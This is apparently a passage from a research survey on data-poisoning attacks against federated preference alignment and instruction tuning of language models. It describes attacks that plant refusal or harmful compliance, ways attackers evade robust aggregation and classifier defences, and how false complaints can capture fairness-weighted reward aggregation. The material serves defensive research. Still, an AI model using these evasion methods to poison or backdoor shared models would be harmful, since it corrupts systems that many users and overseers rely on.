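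The defences transfer less well because both require access to the text, which clients in FedDPO and FedBis do not share. The speed of the attack may not transfer either, because the malicious participant supplied a quarter of the text on which every model trained, and the honest models trained on its answers directly, without any averaging of updates.

### Training a shared model to refuse

Federated instruction tuning uses FedAvg to train a model to imitate example answers. Its models, adapters and server are much the same as in FedDPO, so experiments on it provide the best available evidence on large language models. This evidence is weaker than that from the search experiments only because the clients do not compare answers.

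Ye and colleagues (ICLR 2025) presented an attack in which malicious clients train their local models to comply with harmful requests, so that the shared model does too. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports a similar vulnerability in Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With 20% of clients malicious, the shared model became markedly less safe, and a larger share made it worse. The malicious clients' adapters looked different from honest ones in these experiments, and *Safe-FedLLM* proposes using that difference to filter them out.

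*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* examines the opposite attack, which makes a model refuse harmless questions on a chosen subject. In its experiments, ten clients train adapters for Llama2-7B over 30 rounds. Each honest client has 500 general examples, 3% of them about safety, while each malicious client has 500 examples designed around the target. If the target is men, the malicious examples include refusals to answer questions about men and normal answers to the same questions about other groups, so the model learns to react to the subject rather than the type of question.

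With one malicious client out of ten, the shared model refused 58.75% of questions on the target subject, averaged over four targets: men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. When the client also gave the refusals extra weight in its training loss, the figure rose to 66.25%. The model refused fewer than 10% of questions on other subjects, and its scores for helpfulness and safety hardly changed.

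The study then tested four defences against two malicious clients, with the Democratic Party as the target:

| Defence | Refusals, false data only | Refusals, extra weight as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% |
| Multi-Krum | 92% | 96% |
| FreqFed | 94% | 97% |
| Mesas | 93% | 96% |
| AlignIns | 91% | 94% |

No defence lowered the refusal rate by more than four points. The pooled-data tests in the same paper used 100 questions per subject, and if these tests did too, a drop of four points is four questions. The table covers only one target, so it is not directly comparable with the 58.75% for one malicious client, which covers four.

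According to *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, the same defences do detect attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. Its explanation is that refusal requires a much smaller change. An aligned model already knows how to refuse, and the attacker only has to make it do so more often. If the model currently refuses a share p of questions on a subject, then the smallest KL divergence from the original model that brings the share to α is

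α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

Raising refusals from 5% to 90% requires a change of 2.4 by this formula. Raising a type of answer that the model gives once in a million times to 90% requires a change of at least 12.1. The measurements agree with the theory. The adapters of clients that taught refusal were closer to the previous shared model than honest clients' adapters were, while the adapters of clients that taught harmful compliance were farther away. A defence that looks for distant updates would therefore be more likely to flag honest clients than clients that taught refusal.

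The argument applies directly to preference learning, because RLHF and DPO penalise the same KL divergence. If refusing and answering are the only two options and β = 0.1, the closed-form solution for the best policy shows that raising refusals from 5% to 90% requires a reward advantage of 0.51, which corresponds to 63% of comparisons favouring refusal. Raising the one-in-a-million answer to 90% would require an advantage of 1.6, or 83% of comparisons. A malicious client can also easily fabricate pairs that favour refusal, since any ordinary answer can be the rejected one.

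It is less clear that 10% of clients would be enough in federated preference alignment. The honest clients in this study had general instruction data, with few examples that would counteract refusals on the chosen subject. With preference data, honest clients might hold many pairs in which people preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. DPO would also penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model, which the imitation loss does not do.

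The same paper offers a rare comparison between pooled and federated poisoning. When Llama2-7B trained on pooled data, poisoned examples making up 12% of the dataset produced a refusal rate of 90.5% across the four targets, and 2% produced 68%. In the federation, where one of the ten clients was malicious and held 10% of the examples, the rate was only 58.75%. Averaging across clients seems to have weakened the attack considerably. Differences in the amount of training could explain part of the gap, so the results don't provide a reliable way to convert between a share of data and a share of clients. They do suggest that treating the two as equal overstates the attack's effect when malicious clients train normally.

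### How to test it directly

Jiang and colleagues propose a benchmark that could close the gap. It would divide existing preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback among clients by language, subject or demographic group. One version would include some malicious clients, for example 10%, and measure performance only on the honest ones. This restriction is necessary because the malicious clients' test pairs are false too. If a model ranks 70% of honest pairs correctly and 10% of clients have flipped all their labels, the average over all clients would be 66% even if the attack had no effect.

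The proposal does not specify what the malicious clients do or how many clients there should be. The FedDPO experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Jiang and Sarkar each used five clients, too few for 10% of them to be malicious. Jiang and Sarkar also measured accuracy on the training pairs, which cannot show whether a false preference spreads to new prompts.

Other studies have divided preference data in ways that are better suited to testing attacks. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* treats 34 people as clients, who together made 144,502 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. If an experimenter made three of them malicious, 9% of the clients would be attackers, and the disagreements among the rest would be real. The same paper also simulates 40 clients who differ in whether they like simple or expert explanations and whether they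 like humour. An experimenter knows what every honest simulated client prefers, and so can calculate what effect an attack should have.

Koo and colleagues use up to 100 clients, half with preference pairs about helpfulness and half with pairs about harmlessness, and already compare their method with FedDPO. Ten clients take part in each round. If ten of the 100 were malicious, a round would include one of them on average, but a third of rounds would include none. An experiment with malicious clients would therefore need several runs with different random draws.

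Experiments should test at least random label flips, label flips on one topic, fabricated pairs on that topic and edited model updates. Each attack should be compared with three other runs. A run in which every client is honest gives the normal performance. A run with the malicious clients removed shows how much of the damage comes from losing their honest data. Pooled training on the same corrupted pairs shows what averaging contributes, and varying the number of local steps would show when pooled and federated training begin to differ.

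The most informative quantity to vary is the amount of honest data on the topic. Suppose honest clients have 100 pairs on it, and 80% of them favour answer A. The formula for pooled data predicts that more than 60 fabricated pairs will make the model prefer B. Ten malicious clients could supply 30, 60 or 120 pairs in total to show where the reversal happens. Repeating this with 10 or 1,000 honest pairs would test whether the threshold grows in proportion to the amount of honest data.

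Overall accuracy would not reveal the reversal. If the topic makes up 1% of the test pairs and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points. The test therefore needs a separate set of questions on the topic. A set of 1,000 could measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points. In FedBis, the experimenter should test the selector before it labels any data and the language model afterwards.

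Computing power should not be a serious obstacle. The original FedDPO experiment, with two clients per round, took 2,000 training steps in all. With ten clients per round, a run would take 10,000 steps on adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the comparisons could use a smaller model.

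## Can a server tell an attacker from a client with unusual preferences?

A server that sees only updates cannot tell an attacker from an honest client that would have sent the same update. Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of any client that differs from the rest, on the assumption that honest clients resemble one another. Preference data often break that assumption. Other defences give the server extra information about honest behaviour, and they work only as well as that information. The experiments below trained classifiers or used example answers, so their results apply to flipped preference pairs only by analogy.

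### Rules that compare updates

Suppose that n clients send updates in a round and up to f of them are malicious. An update lists the changes that a client's training made to the shared parameters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 17 defences, describe the standard rules:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes each parameter separately, sorts the n values that clients sent for it, and keeps the middle one.
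- The *trimmed mean* also sorts the values of each parameter. It drops the f largest and the f smallest and averages the rest.
- *Krum* scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It keeps the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. *Multi-Krum* averages the m updates with the lowest scores, often with m = n − f.
- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all n updates. It has no general formula, so the server approximates it step by step.

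All of these rules need an honest majority. If more than half of the values for a parameter are honest, the median lies within the range of honest values. This protects well when honest values are close together, but if they run from −1 to 1, the median can be anywhere in that range. Krum also needs honest updates to be close together, because an honest update gets a low score only if many other honest updates are near it.

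Krum also needs at least 2f + 3 updates to withstand f attackers, so a round needs at least five clients to withstand one. Ye and colleagues' FedDPO experiments used only two clients per round. With two updates, the median is the same as the average, and Krum is undefined.

A server can also weight the median by dataset size, as FedAvg weights its average. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) shows the danger with data from six dermatology centres. One centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median always returns its update, whether or not anyone attacks. A client could therefore choose the shared model by overstating its dataset enough to raise its weight above one half.

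### Nine clients and one number

In a simplified example, the model is a single number, the margin by which it scores answer A above answer B. Five honest clients prefer A and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. Two honest clients prefer B and send −0.9 and −1.0. Two attackers also want B to win and send −1.0 and −1.1.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) defines the server's goal as minimising the average loss of the honest clients. For one training step with equal weights, this means following the mean of the honest updates, which is 0.47. The table shows what each rule returns with f = 2 and, for Multi-Krum, m = 7. In the last column, both attackers instead join the majority and send 1.0.

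| Rule | Attackers send −1.0 and −1.1 | Attackers both send 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Median, geometric median | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.47 | 1.03 |

In the first case, the median blocks the attackers' influence, but also that of the two honest clients who prefer B. It is 0.43 from the honest mean, while the plain average is 0.34 away. Without the attackers, the median does worse. It is 1.0 for the seven honest updates, which is 0.53 from their mean.

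In the first case, Multi-Krum gives exactly the honest mean. It drops the update of −1.1 and one of the two updates of −1.0. It can't distinguish the attacker's −1.0 from the honest client's, but dropping either gives the same average. When the attackers join the majority, Multi-Krum with the same settings discards the updates from both honest dissenters, and plain averaging comes closest to the honest mean.

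### When honest clients differ

The last column is a version of the *mimic attack*, in which all attackers copy the same honest client. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested the mimic attack on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious. When each honest client had different digits, the model was 93% accurate with plain averaging, 64% with the median and 37% with Krum. When all clients had similar data, every rule reached at least 90%.

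The rules can fail without any attacker. In another test, Karimireddy and colleagues used 20 honest clients with different digits and made some digits much rarer than others. Averaging reached 99% accuracy, but the median reached 80% because its model learned only the most common digits.

Taking the coordinate-wise median of client updates can discard clients' preferences even when the clients do not disagree. Suppose that three clients each have preference pairs on a different topic, and that each topic affects a different parameter. They send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median is (0, 0, 0), so the shared model learns nothing. In a real neural network, topics share parameters, which weakens the effect, but preferences found in only a few clients' data are the most likely to be lost.

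Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing*, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. The averages resemble one another more than individual updates do, so the rule is less likely to ignore a minority. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimic attack rose from 64% to 79% for the median and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median. However, one attacker contaminates a whole group, so groups of two can double the malicious share. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, bucketing with Krum averaged 38.5% accuracy on handwritten digits across attacks that manipulate updates, compared with 62.4% for plain averaging.

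The benchmark also shows how much the rules depend on clients having similar data. When clients sent one gradient per round, accuracy under the median rule averaged 91.9% against the same attacks with similar data and 52.3% with dissimilar data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no existing defence is robust when clients' data differ.

Malkani found that unweighted robust rules discounted the smallest hospital most on heart-disease data from four hospitals, but tended to discount larger institutions on two other medical datasets, because those institutions sent the most unusual updates. Excluding a client also deprives the model of what it could have learned from that client's data. When the largest dermatology centre turned malicious, models trained with rules that count every client equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points from the absence of its honest data, and only 2.3 to 3.8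 points from the attack itself.

An attacker may also look ordinary. *Fairis* (2026) points out that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean treat malicious updates as statistical outliers, and that some attacks on a model's fairness are designed to avoid being outliers. The refusal attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, which four defences barely weakened, also produces updates that are not outliers.

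### Why updates alone cannot settle it

Jiang and colleagues give an example of two clients that a server would struggle to separate: a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions, and an attacker spreading misinformation. The argument that no rule can separate them has four premises:

1. The server sees updates but not the preference pairs behind them.
2. A client from the community prefers answers that share its distrust. It trains on those preferences and sends an update u.
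3. The attacker can also send u, for example by fabricating similar pairs and training on them in the normal way.
4. An aggregation rule computes its result from the updates alone, so identical updates produce identical results.

The rule must therefore either accept u from both clients, which lets in the misinformation, or reject it from both, which shuts out the community. Neither more computing power nor watching the client for longer would help, because the attacker can keep behaving as a member of the community would.

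The nine updates show how much error this can cause. Suppose the server knows that exactly two of them are malicious. If those are −1.0 and −1.1, the honest mean is 0.47. If they are 1.1 and 1.2, the honest mean is −0.16. The server receives the same nine numbers in both cases and must give one estimate. Because the two means are 0.63 apart, any estimate is wrong by at least 0.31 in one of the cases. An estimate of 0.16, halfway between them, keeps the error to 0.31 whichever two clients are malicious, while the median, 0.9, could be wrong by 1.06.

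*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same kind of argument, constructing two training problems that look identical to the server but have different solutions. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the squared length of the honest gradient that remains after training is at least proportional to

δζ²,

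where δ is the share of malicious clients and ζ² measures how much honest clients' gradients vary around their mean. Doubling either one doubles the unavoidable error. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) derives a more recent lower bound for the same effect. Without some limit on how much honest clients differ, according to *Robust Distributed Learning*, no meaningful guarantee is possible.

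There is an exception when one model can satisfy every honest client at once. Honest gradients then shrink to zero as training approaches that model, so an attacker who keeps sending large gradients stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues expect most large neural networks to meet this condition, and prove that training can then reach the true optimum if there are few enough attackers. Large models may well meet it when clients ask about different things, but they cannot when two clients label the same pair in opposite ways, because no single model can agree with both. Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, also report convergence guarantees for clients with different data, but these guarantees do not identify which clients are malicious.

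The argument does not apply to attackers who send something no honest client would send. In *FedReason*, a language model decides how much weight each client gets. In both runs, the server excluded all three clients that reversed the sign of their updates, from the first round onward, and did not exclude any honest clients.

An attacker who perfectly imitates one member of a small community gains only one member's influence. The danger is that the attacker could open twenty accounts and make the community look larger than it is. Checking that each client is a separate person or institution would limit this without requiring the server to judge anyone's preferences.

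### Trusted anchors

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the server use updates from a small set of trusted *anchor clients* as examples of honest updates. The server would reject updates that point in a very different direction from the anchors' or have a much larger norm.

FLTrust, one of the defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, works in a similar way, with a small clean dataset at the server in place of anchor clients. In each round the server trains on this dataset to obtain its own update g₀. It gives client i, whose update is g_i, the trust score

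S_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g₀)),

where cos is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. The server then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them with the trust scores as weights.

FLTrust had the best average accuracy in the benchmark against attacks that manipulate updates, with 92.0% on handwritten digits compared with 62.4% for plain averaging. However, the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients'. If the trusted update is 1.0, the rule gives all four negative updates among the nine a score of zero, and the result is exactly 1.0, which is further from the honest mean than the median was. A trusted update of −1.0 would give −1.0. Whoever chooses the anchors therefore chooses which side counts as honest. The server could add an anchor from the distrustful community, but a safe region wide enough to include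 it would also admit the attacker.

Trusted data can replace the assumption that most clients are honest. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only an honest server with trustworthy data and one honest client.

*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted data to protect unusual clients. It studies a form of federated learning that enlarges the updates of clients the model serves badly, so a large update may come from a poorly served client or an attacker. The server holds 20 labelled examples of each class and checks whether a mixture of the classes could explain each update. On one image dataset, the model's accuracy under the worst of seven attacks was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for FLTrust. Across the paper's benchmarks, the method still rejected up to 9.7% of the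 honest updates it was meant to protect.

The guarantees in *FUSE* assume that clients hold different proportions of each class but agree on which examples belong to each class. For preferences, this would mean that clients ask different questions but would choose the same answers. The assumption therefore excludes the disagreement between honest clients that makes attackers hard to identify.

### Prompts with agreed answers

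Jiang and colleagues also propose *semantic invariance filtering*, which checks a client's preferences on prompts where safe behaviour is not in dispute. A server could run each client's adapter or selector on questions such as the one about making a bomb, and reject clients that prefer the response with instructions. To do this, the server also needs a list of prompts on which all honest clients agree.

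*FedReason* offers a rough parallel, since its server tests client models on a small labelled dataset. Three clients with flipped labels scored 5.6%, 7.6% and 13.4% on this test, while an honest client with a skewed mix of data scored 37.6%. A threshold between 13.4% and 37.6% would have separated the attackers from the honest client. The parallel is limited because the test was a classification task with correct answers, and the attackers had flipped labels throughout their data.

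The test is much weaker against a narrow attack. The attackers in the earlier rare-topic example falsified only 5% of their pairs, so they would probably pass a test on agreed prompts. The distrustful community and the attacker spreading misinformation might both refuse to help with a bomb. The list of agreed prompts should not include questions that would separate their views from the majority's, because honest people disagree on those questions. The test also misses a backdoor unless the server happens to include the secret phrase. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that neither anchors nor agreed prompts solve the underlying problem, but they argue that both make attacks harder.

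### A limit on honest disagreement

Jiang and colleagues also propose an explicit limit on how unusual an honest client's preferences may be. The server starts from a *shared prior*, a description of typical preferences, and treats any client whose preferences are too far from it as malicious. They measure how far apart two distributions are with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. All distributions within a chosen distance of the prior form a Wasserstein ball.

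If changing a preference from A to B counts as a distance of 1, the Wasserstein distance between two clients on a single comparison is the difference between their shares for A. If the prior gives A 80% and the radius is 0.3, clients that favour A between 50% and 100% of the time count as honest. A community that favours A 20% of the time is 0.6 away, so the server excludes it even if its preferences are sincere.

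An attacker can stay inside the ball by favouring A 50% of the time. Suppose two of ten equally weighted clients do this and the other eight favour A 80% of the time. The pooled share falls to 74%, and the fitted margin drops from 1.39 to 1.05. In this example, the ball limits the damage but doesn't identify the malicious clients.

This defence is less useful against attacks on one topic. If the server measures distance over a client's whole dataset, flipping 50 of 1,000 labels moves the client by at most 0.05, and a ball that allows for ordinary disagreement would still include that client. The server also has to know the prior, choose the radius and somehow estimate each client's distribution without seeing its preference pairs. Jiang and colleagues propose this as a research direction and have not tested it.

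### Classifiers trained on adapters

*Safe-FedLLM*, from January 2026, uses examples of attacks instead of rules about distance to detect malicious clients. Before federated training, the server trains a linear classifier on labelled adapter updates from simulated honest and malicious clients. The classifier's inputs are changes in the first layer's adapter, rescaled to the same length so that only their direction matters. During federated training, the classifier estimates the probability that each client is malicious, and the server reduces that client's weight accordingly.

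*Safe-FedLLM* did far better than the standard aggregation rules. With three of ten clients malicious, a keyword test classified 51.7% of Llama3.1-8B's answers to harmful requests as safe under FedAvg, 51.5% under the trimmed mean, 60.2% under Multi-Krum and 91.9% under the best version of *Safe-FedLLM*. Without malicious clients, the figure was 90.8%.

That version requires each client to train a second "shadow" adapter, which is used only for detection and stays comparable from round to round. It wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of honest updates, compared with between 2.5% and 17.2% for a version that used only the ordinary adapter.

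These error rates do not show how the classifier would treat honest dissenters, because the experiments included none. In each test, the honest clients drew on one collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, while the malicious clients had harmful material. The classifier had also learned from other samples of the same datasets. To train it for preferences, someone would first have to decide whether to label the distrustful community's updates honest or malicious. The classifier has no basis for deciding this itself, because a client that flips a pair produces the same DPO gradient as a client that sincerely prefers the other answer.

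The method also assumes a known base model and the same random starting point for every client's adapter. The versions without a shadow adapter become less accurate as the shared model changes, so they freeze each client's score after 20 of the 100 rounds. An attacker could behave well for those 20 rounds and keep a high weight for the remaining 80. Against the version with a shadow adapter, an attacker could train the shadow adapter on clean data and the real one on false data, unless the server can verify that both used the same data. *Safe-FedLLM* does not test either attack.

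### The conflict with secure aggregation

All of these checks require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In a typical scheme, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server sums the messages.

With secure aggregation, the server would learn only that the nine clients' updates add up to 1.2. It could compute the average, 0.13, but not the median, because nine numbers with the same sum can have different medians. Krum, the trimmed mean, trust scores and adapter classifiers would also fail because they need the individual updates. Jiang and colleagues recommend secure aggregation for privacy and individual checks for robustness, but they do not discuss how to combine them.

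A compromise is to form groups, reveal only each group's sum and apply a robust rule to the sums. This has the same drawback as bucketing. If the nine clients form three groups of three, two attackers can contaminate two of the groups, leaving only one honest group. Smaller groups preserve the honest majority more often but hide each client among fewer others. The server can still test the combined model on agreed prompts, but a failed test doesn't identify which client caused the problem.

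### What clipping and noise can limit

*Norm clipping* shortens any update longer than a limit M to length M. A client with a tenth of the weight in the average can then move it by at most M/10 per round, so the client can't take over the model in one round by multiplying a malicious update by ten. Moving the model by M takes at least ten rounds of participation, and honest clients' updates can counteract the movement in between.

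In Zhang and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, clipping raised average accuracy from 62.4% to 77.9% under attacks that manipulate updates. It made almost no difference to attacks that use false training data, most of them backdoors, which succeeded 75.6% of the time with clipping and 76.7% without. Such an attack can work through many small updates that never reach the clipping limit.

Clipping can also shrink the updates of honest dissenters the most. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that contradict the model, so a community that disagrees with the shared model may send larger updates than clients whose preferences it already matches. Secure aggregation would require clients to clip their own updates, and a malicious client can skip this step unless the system makes each client prove that its update is within the limit.

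*Differential privacy* adds random noise after clipping, so that the result reveals little about whether any one contributor took part. If the contributor is a whole client, that client's participation changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, requires more noise. With ε = 1, one malicious client could raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to about 2.7%. For five malicious clients working together, the maximum factor is e⁵, or about 148, which is too large to give much protection. A guarantee that covers only single preference pairs is also useless against a malicious client, since a client can fabricate thousands of pairs.

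The noise reduces accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues expect the loss to be especially large for DPO. DPO's gradient is the difference between two similar quantities, so its signal is weak, especially early in training. They conjecture that the number of pairs each client needs grows with 1/(ε²Δ²), where Δ is the smallest preference margin in the client's data. Halving the margin would then require four times as many pairs, so the noise would obscure closely contested preferences first.

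A small experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how large the noise can be. Each client clipped its gradient to length 1 and added noise to all 4,096 trainable parameters. At ε = 1, their formula gives a standard deviation of 4.8 per parameter, which makes the noise about 310 times as long as the longest gradient allowed. Averaging over five clients reduces this ratio only to about 140. The share of test pairs that the models ranked correctly rose and fell irregularly as ε changed, which they attribute to chance in such a small test. The experiment measured only how the noise affected ranking accuracy, not whether it protected against poisoning.

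## What can one dishonest group do when the server combines scores or votes?

When groups send scores instead of model updates, the rule for combining the scores determines how much one dishonest group can change the result. A plain average limits that group's influence, but some rules meant to protect badly served groups let one group override all the others. In these designs a whole country may be one client, so a dishonest group can be a single dishonest operator.

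Nobody appears to have tested these rules with a dishonest group, so the attack results for scores and votes below are calculated from the published formulas. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) suggest future tests in domains with "more adversarial or conflicting preferences".

### Five groups and two answers

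Let r_1 to r_N be the scores that N groups give an answer. The three simplest rules for turning them into one reward R are:

- average: R = (1/N) Σ r_g
- minimum: R = min r_g
- maximum: R = max r_g

Suppose that four honest groups score a good answer A at 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, and a bad answer B at 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. With these groups alone, all three rules put A ahead by 0.5, and so does the median. A fifth group then reports 0 for A and 1 for B:

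| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.20 | B |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |

The minimum rule is meant to protect the worst-off group, but it also lets any group veto an answer by lowering its reward to 0. The attacker cannot raise B's reward above the lowest honest score, so it makes B win by vetoing A. The maximum rule has the opposite weakness, because any group can raise an answer's reward and the other groups cannot lower it.

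Each attacker favours B by 1 and each honest group favours A by 0.5, so if the server averages the scores, B wins only if attackers make up more than a third of the groups. If the server uses the median, A wins until attackers make up half. However, the fifth group's scores would have no effect on the median even if they were sincere.

The veto can also be partial. *APPA* describes a family of rules by Park and colleagues (2024),

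R = (1/a) log( (1/N) Σ exp(a · r_g) ),

which approaches the minimum as a falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as it rises towards infinity. At a = 0 it is defined as the average. With a = −1, A still wins the example by 0.55 to 0.36. The order reverses between a = −5 and a = −6, so a server can lean towards badly served groups to some extent without letting one group decide this comparison.

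### Complaints that buy weight

The adaptive rule in *APPA* gives a group more weight when its running average score is lower, multiplying the weight by about 2.7 for every 0.1 difference. The average starts at 0, and after each round the server updates it to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the group's mean score in that round. A group that reports low scores therefore gains weight, whether or not the scores are true.

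An attacker can gain weight quickly by making false complaints. If the four honest groups report 0.75 on average and the attacker reports 0 for everything, the attacker has 53% of the total weight after one round and 91% after three. A group that had honestly reported 0.75 for a long time would gain weight just as fast once it began to lie. Adding honest groups barely helps, since one attacker among 50 groups still has 97% of the weight once the histories settle.

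A group that scores every answer at 0 gains weight but does not change which answer wins, because it expresses no preference. To favor some answers, the attacker has to score them higher, which raises its history and reduces its weight. It can limit this loss of weight by attacking a narrow topic. If it reports 1 only for bad answers on a topic that makes up 1% of all answers, and 0 for everything else, its history cannot settle above 0.01. In the five-group example, equal histories give A a reward of 0.12 and B 0.08, so A wins. After the attacker scores this way for a long time, A gets less than 0.001 and B gets 0.29, so B wins.

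The honest groups together then have less than 1% of the weight, so their opinions on other topics also have little effect. *APPA* rescales the rewards in each batch to a common spread, which could amplify the remaining honest differences, but the attacker's high scores in the same batch would usually account for much more of that spread.

An attacker could instead oppose the honest groups on every topic, scoring all good answers at 0 and all bad ones at 1. Its average score would then fall as the model improved. When half of the answers are good, the rule still favours A, by 0.12 to 0.08. At 60% good answers it favours B, by 0.14 to 0.07, and at 90% by 0.29 to 0.002. The result reverses at about 55%, if the histories reflect the current mix of answers. Above that point, training would push the model back towards bad answers.

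*APPA* describes the weighting as self-correcting because a group's score history rises as the model serves it better, which lowers the group's weight. A dishonest group can prevent this correction by continuing to report low scores even as the model improves.

The attacker can also keep the adaptive rule switched on. The server returns to plain averaging when its fairness index reaches 0.99. If all honest groups give an answer the same score and one group gives it 0, the index for that answer is 1 − 1/N. With fewer than 100 groups, one group that always gives 0 keeps the index below 0.99, whatever the other groups' scores are. The 2025 version of the rule switches at 0.9, so it would use the plain average for the four honest groups in the example, whose index is 0.98. The attacker lowers the index to 0.72, which turns on the adaptive rule that it can exploit.

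In the 2025 paper, Srewa and colleagues define two of their scores as distances, so 0 means a perfect match. If the server used those scores as printed, the rule would give more weight to well-served groups, and an attacker would gain weight by claiming to be satisfied instead of dissatisfied. *APPA* subtracts the distance from 1, so a low score always means a poor match.

### What honest groups gain

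Fairness rules do help badly served groups when everyone is honest. The largest gain in *APPA*, 28%, came in the ranking task on international survey questions with Gemma-2-2B. The adaptive rule raised the lowest score for any country from 0.359 under plain averaging to 0.461, and the minimum rule raised it to 0.420. But when the same model predicted probabilities, the minimum rule left the worst-served country at 0.808, slightly below the 0.812 under plain averaging. In that test, a server using the minimum rule would have risked a veto without helping the group that the rule is meant to protect.

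The adaptive rule treats every low score as evidence of neglect. Work on fair federated learning, which gives more weight to clients on whose data the model performs badly, shows why this is risky. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied medical image classification where some clients had rare but correctly labelled data and others had wrong labels. The model had a high loss on both groups, so a fair method gave both more weight. Adding a robust method reduced the weight of both. Existing fair methods could do worse than FedAvg when wrong labels were present.

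The proposed remedy is to have each client report a second number, which measures how clearly the model separates the client's images into groups without using the labels. A high loss is suspicious if the images seem easy to separate. But a malicious client can falsify both numbers. The method would also be hard to apply to preferences, because a group that sincerely rejects an answer the model readily produces could look like a group with wrong labels.

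Sun and colleagues also attacked a fair method, in which each client multiplied its update by its own loss before sending it, without their defence. With four attackers added to ten honest clients in each round, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, fell from 77% to between 13% and 15% under three of the seven attacks. They did not test the same attacks on ordinary FedAvg, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the fairness weighting.

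Other systems treat a high loss in the opposite way. *DFedReweighting* (2025) describes a defence that gives almost no weight to updates with an unusually high loss. The paper tests fairness and resistance to attack in separate experiments. A server that needs both at once cannot get them from the loss alone, because fairness requires giving high-loss updates more weight and resistance to attack requires giving them less.

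### Limits on scores and weights

The simplest protection is to limit the range of scores. With scores from 0 to 1 and plain averaging, one group among 50 can change the difference between two answers' average scores by at most 0.04. One of the scores used by Srewa and colleagues, based on KL divergence, has no upper limit, so unless the server caps it, a single report could outweigh all the others in an average. But limits do little to protect the adaptive rule, because the attacks above use only scores between 0 and 1.

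The server could also reject impossible scores, although neither paper proposes this. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to four ordered survey options. The Wasserstein score in *APPA* is 1 − W/3, where W is the average number of steps that probability must move to match the group's opinion. The lowest possible score is 0.18, for a group that unanimously chose the last option, so a report of 0 must be false. But an attacker can invent that unanimous opinion and report 0.18. If honest groups average 0.87 and the attacker keeps its average at 0.18, the attacker's weight is still about 1,000 times that of an honest group.

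A cap on weights would do more to limit a dishonest group. In the final results of *APPA* for Gemma-2-2B on international questions, the worst-served country scored 0.018 below the average when the model predicted probabilities. That gap would give it about 1.2 times the weight of an average country. On the American surveys, the worst-served group would get about 1.35 times the average weight. A cap at 1.5 times an equal share would therefore have left this extra weight almost intact at the end of training. The cap would have removed much more of the extra weight in the ranking task on the American surveys, where the worst-served group for Llama-3.2-3B was 0.214 behind, which corresponds to 8.5 times the weight.

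In the five-group example, A wins narrowly, 0.106 to 0.101, if the server caps each group's weight at 1.5 times an equal share, but B wins if the cap is twice an equal share. With 20 groups, even the looser cap limits one attacker to 10% of the weight, and A wins comfortably if the other groups score the answers like the four honest ones. Several dishonest groups would each get a capped weight, so the server still has to prevent one operator from registering as many groups.

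Raising the constant 0.1 in the weight formula to 1 would also reduce the effect of false complaints. A gap of 0.75 would then multiply a group's weight by 2.1 instead of 1,800. But an honestly reported gap of 0.018 would increase the weight by only 2%, so the rule would barely help a group that is slightly worse off. A cap limits extreme weights while preserving the effect of small gaps.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that exaggeration is a natural strategy when people rate answers on a scale, so a server may receive false scores even from groups that only want the model to serve them better.

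### Capturing a majority in FedBiscuit

FedBiscuit combines the votes of several selectors instead of clients' scores. With three selectors, attackers who control one of them decide the result only when the other two disagree.

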